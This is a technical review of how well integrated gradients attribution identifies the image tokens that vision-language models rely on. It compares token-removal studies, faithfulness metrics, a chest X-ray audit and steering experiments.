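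For image tokens, the result also depends on which weights one randomises and how one compares the scores. Suppose the language model gets random weights but the encoder and projector stay unchanged. Each token is then as far from its baseline as before, and only the gradients change. If the random model's gradients have similar lengths for all tokens and point in no particular direction, the typical absolute score is proportional to that distance. A heatmap of absolute scores may then highlight the same tokens, those far from their baselines, before and after randomisation, while the signs of the scores become close to random. Comparing rankings by both signed and absolute score would reveal this. If only the absolute rankings stay similar, the natural next control is a comparison against norm-matched tokens, which tests whether the trained model's ranking contains anything beyond distance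 from the baseline.

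## What happened when top-ranked tokens were removed from vision-language models?

Two studies removed the image tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest and compared the damage with that from removing random tokens. Neo and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 and a related model, LLaVA-Phi, in 2024. Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and one InternVL-3.5 model in 2026. In both studies, removing the top-ranked tokens did far more damage than removing random ones, and removing the tokens over the object did even more.

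The researchers in both studies wanted to know whether a vision-language model keeps its information about an object in the tokens over that object. They included the top-ranked tokens as a demanding comparison, not to evaluate integrated gradients, which may be why both papers give few details about how the scores were computed.

### Small objects in LLaVA-1.5

Neo and colleagues used photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They selected pictures with fewer than four labelled objects and a small target object that appeared only once. They asked the model about the target in the original picture, then again after covering the target with noise. They kept an image only if the model identified the object in the original but not in the covered version, which excluded pictures where the model could guess the object from its surroundings. This left 4,318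 images.

They removed tokens between the projector and the language model, replacing each with the average token from 50,000 ImageNet photographs. There were three tasks:

- The model described the image, and the researchers checked whether the description contained the object's name.
- The model answered "Is there a [o] in this image?", and they checked whether "Yes" changed to "No".
- For 100 hand-picked images, the model answered a question such as "What is on the bed?", with its reply already started as "It is a".

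They ranked the tokens by integrated gradients, computed for the logit of "Yes" with 50 steps. The table shows how many of LLaVA-1.5's originally correct answers became wrong. "Neighbours" are the tokens immediately around the object.

| Tokens removed | Number of tokens | Descriptions | Yes/no answers | Short answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Top-ranked | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Random | 40 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
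| Random | 250 | 24.4% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Object | 12.6 on average | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object and neighbours | 33.4 on average | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Object and two rings of neighbours | 60 on average | 76.9% | 64.1% | 92.2% |

Removing the 40 top-ranked tokens, 7% of the image, changed between a third and a half of the answers, while removing 40 random tokens changed almost none. On every task, even removing 250 random tokens, 43% of the image, did less damage than removing the top-ranked 40. But removing scattered random tokens is a weak control for testing whether the top-ranked tokens are necessary. Removing the object and its neighbours is a much harder comparison, and it did more damage than removing the top-ranked tokens, with slightly fewer tokens removed.

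### How many images is that?

The percentages for LLaVA-1.5 probably come from far fewer than 4,318 images. Neo and colleagues don't give the number of answers behind each figure, but it can be estimated from the decimals. On the first two tasks, the unrounded figures for the object and its neighbours are 71.79% and 51.28%, which are 28/39 and 20/39. For the object alone they are 33.33% and 15.38%, or 13/39 and 6/39. Only 40 of the roughly 10,000 possible percentages with two decimals are fractions of 39, so all four figures would be very unlikely to be among them if the sample were much larger. The random-token figures for descriptions fit a denominator of 41 instead, and the short answers fit 90, which is plausible if LLaVA-1.5 originally got 90 of the 100 hand-picked questions right.

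This is an inference, and the paper doesn't explain why the sample would be so small. If it is right, the main results have these approximate 95% confidence intervals:

| Tokens removed | Descriptions | Yes/no answers | Short answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Top-ranked | 19 of 39 (34–64%) | 14 of 39 (23–52%) | 45 of 90 (40–60%) |
| Random (40) | 1 of 41 (0–13%) | 0 of 39 (0–9%) | 0 of 90 (0–4%) |
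| Object and neighbours | 28 of 39 (56–83%) | 20 of 39 (36–66%) | 78 of 90 (78–92%) |

The advantage of top-ranked tokens over random ones is well supported on all three tasks, but the advantage of object tokens over top-ranked ones is well supported only for the short answers. For the yes/no question, the latter advantage amounts to six images, and the strength of the evidence depends on how much the two sets of changed answers overlap, which the published percentages don't show. If removing the object's tokens changed every answer that removing the top-ranked tokens changed, plus six more, a paired test gives a p-value of 0.03. If each removal changed some answers that the other didn't, ten for the object's tokens and four for the top-ranked tokens, the p-value is 0.18.

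The LLaVA-Phi results seem to rest on more images, since the percentages are consistent with 1,140 descriptions, 488 yes/no answers and 53 short answers. Removing the tokens for the object and its neighbours changed 82.9%, 86.5% and 96.2% of these, respectively, while removing 60 random tokens changed 9.4%, 0.4% and 3.8%. Neo and colleagues report that removing object tokens also did more damage in this model than removing a similar number of top-ranked tokens, so the order of the three token sets by damage doesn't depend on the 39 images.

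The contrast between object and random tokens also holds for video. *CircuitProbe* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test without integrated gradients, again keeping only examples where the model failed once the object was covered. In the video version of LLaVA-NeXT, replacing an average of 354 object tokens left 17.3% of the correct answers to open-ended questions intact, while replacing 500 random tokens left 93.3%.

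Replacing random tokens usually has little effect, but the control is still worth running, as results for another model in that study show. In the image version of LLaVA-OneVision, replacing 100, 500 or 900 random tokens lowered accuracy on the same questions by 14.8%, 15.1% and 14.7%, respectively. Because the drop didn't grow with the number of tokens, it probably didn't come from lost evidence. More likely, some answers were so close to changing that any disturbance changed them. Replacing the object's tokens lowered accuracy by 59.5%, but about a quarter of that drop also occurs when random tokens are replaced.

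### Naming objects and drawing boxes

Schaumlöffel and colleagues used a larger sample and a wider range of objects. They started with COCO's validation photographs, corrected errors in the labels, and kept objects that covered 0.4% to 60% of the picture and were the only ones of their kind in it. To filter these further, they erased each object and filled in the background with an image-repair program. They kept only the objects that all three models identified in the original photograph and failed to identify in the edited one, which left 2,248 objects in 1,720 photographs.

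Each model had two tasks. In the naming task, it listed the objects in the picture, choosing from COCO's categories, and the answer was correct if the list included the target. In the box task, it gave the coordinates of a box around the target. The researchers scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the true box by the total area the two covered. They then calculated the shares of boxes that scored above 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and averaged the three.

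They ranked tokens by integrated gradients, computed for the logit of the correct class in the naming task and for the coordinates in the box task. They again replaced removed tokens with an average ImageNet token. They counted a token as an object token if its patch overlapped the object's outline by at least one pixel, and these made up 8% of LLaVA's image tokens on average.

The table compares removals of similar size. For LLaVA, all three sets contain about 8% of the tokens. For InternVL-3.5, the top-ranked and random sets each contain 16%, and the object tokens make up about 13% of the thumbnail and 10% of the larger tiles. The last column shows the drop from removing top-ranked tokens divided by the drop from removing object tokens.

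| Model and task | Intact | Random removed | Top-ranked removed | Object removed | Top-ranked drop ÷ object drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, boxes | 35.3% | 35.1% | 15.8% | 5.9% | 66% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, naming | 58.1% | 56.6% | 44.0% | 19.4% | 37% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, boxes | 47.0% | 45.3% | 13.1% | 7.4% | 86% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, naming | 65.3% | 63.9% | 49.2% | 31.4% | 47% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B, boxes | 72.6% | 70.5% | 16.2% | 11.3% | 92% |
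| InternVL-3.5-8B, naming | 83.3% | 83.0% | 71.0% | 33.2% | 25% |

With 2,248 objects, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so chance can't explain the differences between removing top-ranked tokens and removing random ones. The accuracies for random tokens are averages over three seeds, which gave very similar results. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.08 points for boxes and 0.29 for naming.

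Removing the top-ranked tokens reduced InternVL-3.5's performance nearly as much as removing the object tokens when it drew boxes, but only a quarter as much when it named objects. For this model, the comparison slightly overstates the effect of the top-ranked tokens because more of them were removed. With the top-ranked 8% removed, box accuracy was 30.1%, well above the 11.3% without the object tokens.

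The same pattern appeared on Pascal VOC, a second set of photographs with 1,957 objects. Here Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed either top-ranked or random tokens, in each case exactly as many as there were object tokens.

| Model and task | Intact | Random removed | Top-ranked removed | Object removed | Top-ranked drop ÷ object drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, boxes | 52.4% | 50.4% | 22.6% | 9.5% | 69% |
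| LLaVA-1.5-7B, naming | 73.4% | 73.0% | 57.2% | 31.4% | 38% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, boxes | 63.7% | 61.1% | 20.8% | 18.6% | 95% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, naming | 83.0% | 84.5% | 74.4% | 54.8% | 30% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B, boxes | 85.8% | 83.8% | 27.0% | 26.4% | 99% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B, naming | 97.1% | 97.3% | 89.3% | 52.9% | 17% |

On the box task, the two larger models did about as badly without the top-ranked tokens as without the object tokens, while LLaVA-1.5-7B showed a clear gap between the two on both sets of photographs. On the naming task, removing the object tokens hurt performance at least twice as much as removing the top-ranked tokens in every case.

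On COCO, removing more top-ranked tokens generally didn't reduce object naming as much as removing the object's own tokens did. LLaVA-1.5-7B named 37.3% of the objects with 16% of its tokens removed, 29.1% with 32% removed, and 32.3% with 48% removed. It did better without the top-ranked 48% than without the 8% of tokens over the object. InternVL-3.5 named 59.5% of the objects without its top-ranked 48%, compared with 33.2% without the object tokens. Only LLaVA-1.5-13B fell slightly below its object-token result, to 28.7%. Many of the object tokens must have ranked in the lower half, because otherwise removing the top half would have removed the object too.

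### Removing the longest tokens

Both studies also tested register tokens, the outliers with unusually large norms that Darcet and colleagues found to hold information about the whole image. If the language model got its knowledge of objects mainly from these tokens, removing them should have severely harmed its performance.

It did almost nothing. Neo and colleagues removed every token whose length was more than two standard deviations from the average, about three per image. In LLaVA-1.5 this changed 5.1% of the descriptions, none of the yes/no answers and 3.3% of the short answers, which is probably two, zero and three answers. Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed tokens more than two standard deviations above the average, with these results:

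| Model | Boxes, intact | Boxes, register tokens removed | Naming, intact | Naming, register tokens removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 35.3% | 35.1% | 58.1% | 59.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 47.0% | 46.5% | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 72.6% | 72.6% | 83.3% | 83.4% |

So these tokens aren't necessary for finding or naming an object. They may still contain information about it that other tokens also contain, and they may matter for questions about the whole scene, which neither study tested. The two studies may also have looked at different outliers, because Darcet and colleagues measured length inside the encoder, while Neo and colleagues appear to have measured it after the projector, which could change which tokens are longest.

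An observation about a photograph of apples supports the same conclusion. When Neo and colleagues decoded the image tokens inside the language model as words, some background tokens came out as numbers, as if they held a count of the apples. Removing those tokens hardly changed the model's description, and some of the numbers still appeared at the same positions, so the language model had probably produced them itself.

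The register result also helps check integrated gradients. With a zero baseline, the top of the ranking could consist largely of long vectors like the register tokens. But removing the top-ranked 1% of tokens lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's naming accuracy by 5.4 points, while removing its register tokens, also about 1%, raised it by 1.4. In InternVL-3.5, removing the top-ranked 1% lowered the score on boxes by 10.2 points, while removing the register tokens, about 4% of the image, did not lower it. Vector length alone therefore doesn't explain why the top-ranked tokens scored highly.

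### Why did the object tokens do more damage?

Some of the gap may come from how the researchers chose the images. Both filters keep a photograph only if the model fails once the object's pixels are removed. Removing the object's tokens is nearly the same intervention at a later stage, so it is almost guaranteed to change many answers on these images. With ordinary photographs, models often answer from context, so a good ranking would score context tokens highly, and removing the object tokens would change fewer answers. The filters make sense for studying how a model handles objects, but they make object tokens an unusually strong baseline.

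The filter can't be the whole explanation, because a perfect ranking should have found the object tokens in these images too. Neither study tested why integrated gradients didn't find them, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

Image tokens may be redundant, with several containing the same evidence, so that the model needs only a few of them. The naming task gives fairly good evidence of this. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed only the interior of each object, leaving a border one token wide, LLaVA-1.5-7B's naming accuracy fell by just 2.8 points, compared with 38.7 when they removed the whole object. The interior result is somewhat misleading, because an object two tokens wide has no interior and so loses nothing. Evidence also spreads outside the object. Neo and colleagues used only images for which covering the object's pixels made the model fail, yet removing the object's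 tokens after the encoder changed only a third of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions. Removing one ring of neighbouring tokens as well raised that to 72%. Some of those neighbours may cover a small part of the object, and others have probably picked up information about it in the encoder.

InternVL-3.5 has a further source of duplication because it receives each object in both the thumbnail and the tiles. Removing the object's tokens from the thumbnail alone lowered the naming score by 9.5 points, and removing them from the tiles alone lowered it by 6.6. Removing both lowered it by 50.1. Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe this as synergy between the two views, not redundancy, but for naming it looks like the OR gate described earlier, in which either copy is enough. A ranking has to identify both copies for removal to lower the score much. The thumbnail matters much more for boxes, where the score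 fell by 36.4 points without the thumbnail's object tokens, 9.7 without the tiles' and 61.4 without either. A ranking that finds the object only in the thumbnail would therefore do well on boxes and badly on naming, which matches the results.

Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, though. Integrated gradients gives duplicated tokens positive scores too, so they should still rank above irrelevant ones. Something else must have caused other tokens to outrank some of the object's tokens. Redundancy explains why the few object tokens left in place were enough to preserve the answer. Neither paper reports what share of each object's tokens was in the top-ranked set. That would be the most useful additional number, because redundancy is the main problem if the share was high and the ranking is if it was low.

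Researchers could measure redundancy directly by adapting a test from *Beyond Intermediate States* (2025), a study of redundant image tokens in LLaVA-NeXT. The test replaces one token in a 3 by 3 block and measures how much the model's output for that block changes, then replaces all nine and measures how much the model's output for the full image changes. If each of nine tokens over a dog has a small effect alone but all nine have a large effect together, they contain duplicate evidence.

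The ranking may have done worse in the naming task because it explained a different quantity from the one the task measures. The model can mention the object anywhere in its list, but a logit belongs to one position in the answer, so the class logit at that position may be only loosely related to whether the object makes the list. The coordinates are much closer to what the box task measures, and the ranking did much better there. Neo and colleagues had a similar mismatch when they took a ranking for the "Yes" logit and used it to test descriptions and short answers. In their yes/no task, the target and the test nearly matched, but removing the top-ranked tokens still changed fewer answers than removing the object and its neighbours (14 against 20, if the sample was 39). Some mismatch remained even there, because a switch from "Yes" to "No" depends on the difference between two logits, and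 they explained only one.

A ranking for one output can certainly be wrong for another. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, removed object tokens from photographs of two objects and tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two tasks. Without the first object's tokens, its accuracy at drawing a box around that object fell from 84.5% to 19.6%. Its accuracy at saying how the two objects were arranged, for example which was on the left, fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%, and an equal number of random tokens brought it down to 95.4%. The same tokens were necessary for the box and almost irrelevant to the arrangement. Perhaps the second object's place in the picture was enough of a clue, since the researchers removed only one object at a time. Removing a ring of neighbours as well lowered the accuracy to 89.7%, against 94.5% for random tokens. (They found small drops in LLaVA-1.5-7B too, but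 it started at 24.8% on a question with four options, so it had hardly anything to lose.)

The ranking might also do better on boxes simply because they are easier to get wrong. Removing a random 48% of the tokens lowered InternVL-3.5's score by 13.6 points on boxes and 1.6 on naming. Losing part of an object can move an edge of the box enough to make it wrong, while the remaining part still identifies the object. In another experiment that supports this, Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied tokens from inside an object into the positions around it, and the predicted box grew to include the copies. If boxes depend on the full extent of the object and names on any part of it, removing the two-thirds of an object that a ranking finds could hurt boxes nearly as much as removing all of it, but have very little effect on naming.

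Schaumlöffel and colleagues ranked tokens by "attribution magnitude", which suggests that they ignored the sign. The top of such a ranking includes tokens that count against the correct class, and removing those should help the model. This would fit LLaVA-1.5-7B's recovery from 29.1% to 32.3% as the removed share rose from 32% to 48%, although removing distracting background could have the same effect. Repeating the naming test with signed scores would show whether ignoring the sign explains the recovery, and it would take little extra work because only the ranking changes, not the gradients. Neo and colleagues removed the tokens with the "highest attribution scores", which sounds like a signed ranking, but they don't explain how they combined the thousands of scores within each token into one.

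Neither paper states which baseline it used, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues also don't state the number of steps. A vector of zeros could have caused the numerical problem described earlier for Vicuna. An average token would have matched the replacement value used in the ablation, and matching the two usually helps. The top 1% of tokens weren't just long vectors, which removes one worry about a baseline of zeros, but that baseline could still have made the rest of the ranking worse. Anyone reproducing these results would have to guess the baseline or find it in the code.

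These explanations are compatible. The evidence for redundancy is the most direct, at least for naming, because it comes from removing parts of the same objects in the same models.

### Only half of the test

Both studies removed the top-ranked tokens and kept everything else, which tests whether those tokens are necessary. Neither study tested whether the top-ranked tokens are sufficient by keeping only them. Sufficiency can't be inferred from the removal results, since EAGLE's experiments with captions showed that a ranking can do very well on one of these tests and poorly on the other.

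With the top-ranked 8% of tokens removed, LLaVA-1.5-7B could still name 44.0% of the objects, so the remaining 92% of tokens were enough to identify those objects.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to a sufficiency test with their video models, though they tested object tokens rather than top-ranked ones. After removing an object's tokens, they filled the same positions with the language model's own vector for the object's name, such as "towel" for a towel. On open-ended questions, accuracy recovered from 17.3% to 82.9% of the intact score. Inserting a wrong name lowered accuracy, so the model was using the content of the inserted vectors. The name apparently supplied most of what the model needed from those positions, although the model could still use the rest of the video.

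A proper sufficiency test on the photographs used by Schaumlöffel and colleagues would keep only the top-ranked 46 of LLaVA's 576 tokens, replace the rest, and compare the result with keeping 46 random tokens and with keeping the object's own tokens. Keeping random tokens would be a harder baseline to beat than removing them was, because 46 random tokens usually include a few from the object, and the removal experiments suggest that a few may be enough for the model to name it.

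## How does integrated gradients compare with random scores and other attribution methods?

In a 2026 comparison of eight attribution methods on vision-language models, integrated gradients did slightly better than random scores and worse than three methods that follow the model's attention. In an audit of chest X-ray models, covering the patches it scored highest tended to have little effect on the answer. Yet researchers who used attribution scores to steer language models got their best results with integrated gradients. These tests differ too much to support a single ranking of methods, but their differences help explain when integrated gradients does well.

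### The other methods

| Method | How it scores a token or patch |
|---|---|
| Input times gradient | Multiplies each number by its gradient at the real input and adds up the products |
| Attention rollout | Multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much of each token reaches the output position |
| AttnLRP | Divides the output among the tokens one layer at a time, working backwards, with special rules for attention |
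| Grad-CAM | Weights the feature maps of one layer by their average gradients, adds them up and sets negative totals to 0 |
| Occlusion | Covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in the output |

Input times gradient is integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros and a single step, taken at the real input. It takes little computation but has the problem with flat functions that integrated gradients was designed to solve.

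Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), who test 13 attribution methods on image classifiers in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, give the rule for attention rollout as

$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}$$

Here $A_L$ holds the average attention weights in layer $L$, and the identity matrix $I$ accounts for each layer adding its result to the existing vector. Rollout doesn't take the answer into account, so it gives the same scores for "Yes" and "No" as possible next words. It also can't give a negative score.

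Gradients are noisy in transformers for a reason that Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) explain in *DAVE*. An attention layer multiplies its input by weights that themselves depend on the input. In the simplest case the output is $a(x)\,x$, and its derivative is

$$a(x) + a'(x)\,x$$

The first term is the weight that the layer applied. The second reflects how that weight would change if the input changed slightly, and it can be large and erratic. Wróbel and colleagues discard the second term in their method, but integrated gradients has to keep it because completeness holds only for the full gradient. Averaging over the path smooths some of the noise if there are enough steps.

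### When the question gives the answer away

Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, argue that deletion and insertion curves are a poor way to compare rankings of image patches, because vision-language models can answer many questions from the text alone. Suppose a model asked for the colour of a banana gives "yellow" a probability of 0.95 with the original image and 0.93 with the whole image blurred. Both curves probably stay near 0.94 whatever order the patches are in, so a perfect ranking and a random one both get an area of about 0.94 on each curve. That is a terrible score for deletion, where lower is better, and an excellent one for insertion, where higher is better.

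The deletion curve is correct for the banana, since the model could answer without those patches. But questions that give the answer away can't help distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. They also dilute the average, so a method can look worse on one benchmark than on another only because the first has more of these questions.

The share of such questions varies widely. In *MMGist* (2026), models given only the text of the questions scored 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions. Many of these questions are multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers were guesses. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and only 5% to 9% without it.

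One remedy is to drop the questions that don't need the image. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) blurred each image completely and kept only the questions where this clearly lowered the probability of every model's answer. That left between 34% and 47% of the questions in three benchmarks, whose creators had tried to write questions that need the image. This makes the comparison fairer but limits it to questions on which the models rely on the image.

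Ky and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods and random scores twice, once by removing image patches and once by removing words, and the two rankings were unrelated (Kendall correlation −0.06). This is further evidence against the usual curves, but it is weaker than it seems. A method can be good at ranking words and bad at ranking patches, so the two rankings of methods could differ even if both tests were sound.

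### Measuring how words and image work together

The alternative that Ky and colleagues propose is to remove the top-ranked patches and the top-ranked words, separately and together. If $p$ is the probability of the model's original answer, the interaction is

$$p_{\text{all}} - p_{-\text{image}} - p_{-\text{words}} + p_{-\text{both}}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.9 with the full input, 0.2 with the top patches removed, 0.3 with the top words removed and 0.2 with both removed. The interaction is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6. This is the difference between two drops, since removing the patches lowers $p$ by 0.7 when the words are present but by only 0.1 when they aren't. The interaction is high when the patches matter because of the words, as when the model has to find something the question mentions.

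The table compares this invented example with three others.

| What the model needs | All | Without top patches | Without top words | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patches and words together | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Words only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Patches only | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Either one | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.7 |

Ky and colleagues compute the interaction at 11 removal levels, from none of the patches and words to all of them. They do the same for insertion, starting with a blurred image and masked words, and average the two results.

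The measure doesn't count evidence that comes from the image alone. If a photograph shows a large stop sign and the model would read it out whatever the question, a ranking that puts the sign's patches first gets an interaction of 0, the same as a ranking that picks out nothing relevant. So a low interaction doesn't show that a ranking of image patches is unfaithful.

The last row is more awkward because it resembles the case Ky and colleagues use to criticise the older curves, in which a model can answer from either the image or the text. A perfect ranking removes both copies of the evidence at once, so its interaction falls to −0.7 almost immediately. A random ranking leaves some of the evidence in place for longer, so its interaction stays near 0 and it gets the better score. This is probably rare in practice, since a model can seldom answer correctly without the question, but the measure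 doesn't solve the problem of duplicated evidence in general.

Random scores also get more than 0 on average, because every ranking reaches the same interaction once everything has been removed. A good ranking only reaches it sooner, so the useful number is a method's lead over random scores.

To validate their measure, Ky and colleagues compared it with the Shapley interaction index, which averages the same kind of interaction over many combinations of the other inputs. On 200 questions, with the inputs grouped into eight blocks, the two had a rank correlation of 0.92. Their measure took 11 seconds per question, while the index took 281. The correlation is good evidence that the measure approximates the index, but it does not show that the index measures faithfulness.

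### What the comparison found

Ky and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and a small InternVL model on three benchmarks chosen to discourage the models from answering from text alone. The paper calls the InternVL model InternVL-3.5-2B, but its appendix lists the older InternVL2-2B. In the table, gradient-weighted rollout is a version of rollout that takes the answer into account, and LLaVA-CAM and TAM are recent methods made for vision-language models.

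| Method | CV-Bench | MMStar | RePOPE | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AttnLRP | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
| Attention rollout | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.101 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.110 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.099 |
| Input times gradient | 0.092 | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.089 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.084 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
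| TAM | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.070 | 0.081 |
| Random | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.068 | 0.073 |

Integrated gradients beats random scores by 0.016, a little over half of AttnLRP's lead of 0.029. Results varied much more than this between questions, with a standard deviation of 0.12 for integrated gradients, but there were enough questions to make its lead statistically significant on all three benchmarks.

Most of that lead came from InternVL, where integrated gradients was 0.030 to 0.036 ahead of random scores, depending on the benchmark. The lead was 0.004 to 0.016 in Qwen2.5-VL and only 0.001 to 0.007 in LLaVA-1.5.

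The results were worse when Ky and colleagues changed only the image patches. Across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, the insertion area minus the deletion area was between −0.013 and 0.022 for integrated gradients, compared with −0.005 to 0.003 for random scores. Questions whose wording gives away the answer can't fully explain these low values. On the same questions, attention rollout got 0.065 to 0.150 in LLaVA-1.5 and 0.158 to 0.212 in InternVL, so a better ranking of patches could score higher in those two models. In Qwen2.5-VL, every method was within 0.01 of zero, so the test could hardly distinguish any of them from chance.

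The way Ky and colleagues ran integrated gradients may have contributed. They used only 5 steps from a black image, a tenth of Captum's default, so the scores may have contained a lot of numerical error. That would also explain why integrated gradients did no better than input times gradient, which needs only one step. AttnLRP was at a disadvantage too, because the researchers had to leave out a rule that its inventors recommend for image encoders. The rule had produced invalid numbers.

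The random scores for the words in LLaVA-1.5 on RePOPE look odd. Adding words in a random order is statistically the same as removing them in a random order, so insertion minus deletion should average about 0, but it averaged −0.633. RePOPE's questions nearly all have the form "Is there a dog in the image?", so one likely cause is that every question used the same random order. If so, integrated gradients' lead of 0.001 in that model is over one order that happened to score badly, and is little evidence of how the method compares with chance.

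It is also surprising that rollout did almost as well as AttnLRP, because rollout can't distinguish evidence for "Yes" from evidence for "No". A method may do well on this measure mostly by finding the tokens that matter to the question, whichever answer they support, but people usually want more than that from an attribution score.

### Chest X-rays

Sadanandan and Behzadan compared attribution scores with the effects of occlusion. They used MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model that represents an X-ray with a 16 by 16 grid of tokens, and two other versions trained to answer reworded questions more consistently. They covered each of the 256 patches with grey, one at a time, and measured the size of the shift in the model's preference for its answer, regardless of direction. They correlated these sizes with each method's scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed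 perfectly.

| Method | Original model | Trained on some layers | Trained on all layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Integrated gradients | −0.276 | −0.208 | −0.281 |
| Raw attention | −0.263 | −0.202 | −0.253 |
| Attention rollout | −0.257 | −0.178 | −0.238 |
| Gradient times attention | −0.243 | −0.189 | −0.258 |
| Winsor-CAM | −0.059 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| RISE | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

Integrated gradients did worst in all three models, by a small margin. Winsor-CAM is related to Grad-CAM. RISE covers many random combinations of regions and averages the outputs. Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute RISE's near-zero correlations to the models' weak response to random covering.

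The audit also included location controls, but these tested attention, not integrated gradients. On 637 X-rays, the researchers measured how much of the original model's strongest attention fell inside the box a radiologist had drawn around the finding. The radiologist's box had the lowest coverage, at 0.037, compared with 0.042 for a shifted box, 0.052 for a random box far away and 0.048 for a random box of a different size.

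To check that their tests could detect a good heatmap, Sadanandan and Behzadan applied Grad-CAM to two ordinary X-ray classifiers. Both classifiers' heatmaps matched radiologists' outlines significantly better than shuffled heatmaps did. For one classifier, revealing the highest-scoring areas first gave an insertion area of 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order. These results support the location and insertion tests. They don't support the single-patch occlusion test, which gave integrated gradients its negative correlations, because its reported results don't include the classifiers.

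Single-patch occlusion is a questionable standard because it misses evidence that appears in more than one patch. For a finding as large as an enlarged heart, the recorded shifts in the output could be mostly noise, so even perfect scores might not match them.

Noise alone would give a correlation near 0, though, and these correlations are clearly negative. One possible reason is that signed scores were compared with unsigned shifts. Suppose three patches have true effects of 3, 1 and −4, and a method's scores match them exactly. Without signs, the effects are 3, 1 and 4, so the third patch ranks first by effect and last by score, and the rank correlation is −0.5. Sadanandan and Behzadan don't say whether they used signed or absolute scores for integrated gradients. A sign mismatch can't explain the results for raw attention, whose weights are never negative.

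Another possibility is that grey squares cause the largest shifts where they look most out of place, such as on the black border of an X-ray, rather than where the evidence is. But the researchers report that no replacement value they tried gave a positive correlation. The sign also depends on the images, since the correlation between attention and occlusion was slightly positive on a second collection of X-rays, between 0.05 and 0.06 in all three versions of the model.

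A fairer test would cover a whole region. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this with another model, CheXagent, comparing the effect of covering the radiologist's box with that of covering a random region of the same size. On one collection, covering the box had a far larger effect, whether they used grey or blur. On the other, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Covering all the patches that integrated gradients ranked highest in MedGemma at once would show whether its scores also fail this kind of test.

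### More favourable results

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) used integrated gradients for a practical purpose in *GRAINS*. Their method steers a model towards better answers without retraining it:

1. Take 50 examples, each with a preferred and a dispreferred answer.
2. Score every token for the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities.
3. Mask the tokens that most favour the preferred answer, and separately those that most favour the other one, and record how the model's internal activations change.
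4. Combine these changes into one direction per layer, and add it to the activations whenever the model answers a new question.

They compared several ways of choosing tokens for steering in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 50.1% without steering, 52.8% with randomly chosen tokens, 55.4% with the plain gradient and 58.2% with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients reached 59.8%, again with only 5 steps. It was best on two benchmarks and just behind SmoothGrad on the third. Randomly chosen tokens account for 2.7 points of the improvement over no steering, so choosing tokens by their integrated gradients scores added about 7 points.

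This tests whether tokens are useful for steering, which they can be without being necessary or sufficient for an answer. Nguyen and colleagues also steered vision-language models, but they didn't compare attribution methods in those experiments. LLaVA-1.6-7B preferred the safer of two responses 40.2% of the time without steering, 46.5% when the tokens came only from the image, 44.3% when they came only from the text and 48.4% when they could come from either. The image tokens that integrated gradients selected evidently helped somewhat, though the experiment has no random-token control for the image.

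Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) tested integrated gradients more directly, though on text, in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They trained a small module to edit a language model's activations at every token, so that the model behaves as though its prompt had or hadn't included a suggestion. They used integrated gradients to score each edit, then removed edits one at a time and measured the effect. The median rank correlation between score and effect was 0.58 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.68 in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Using only the size of each edit as its score gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53, so integrated gradients added information beyond size.

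These correlations are much better than those for chest X-rays, but the test was easier. The path began with every edit at zero, and removing an edit also set it to zero, so the baseline matched the replacement value. For each response, the researchers tested only the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones, which is less demanding than ranking 256 patches. They also didn't test image tokens.

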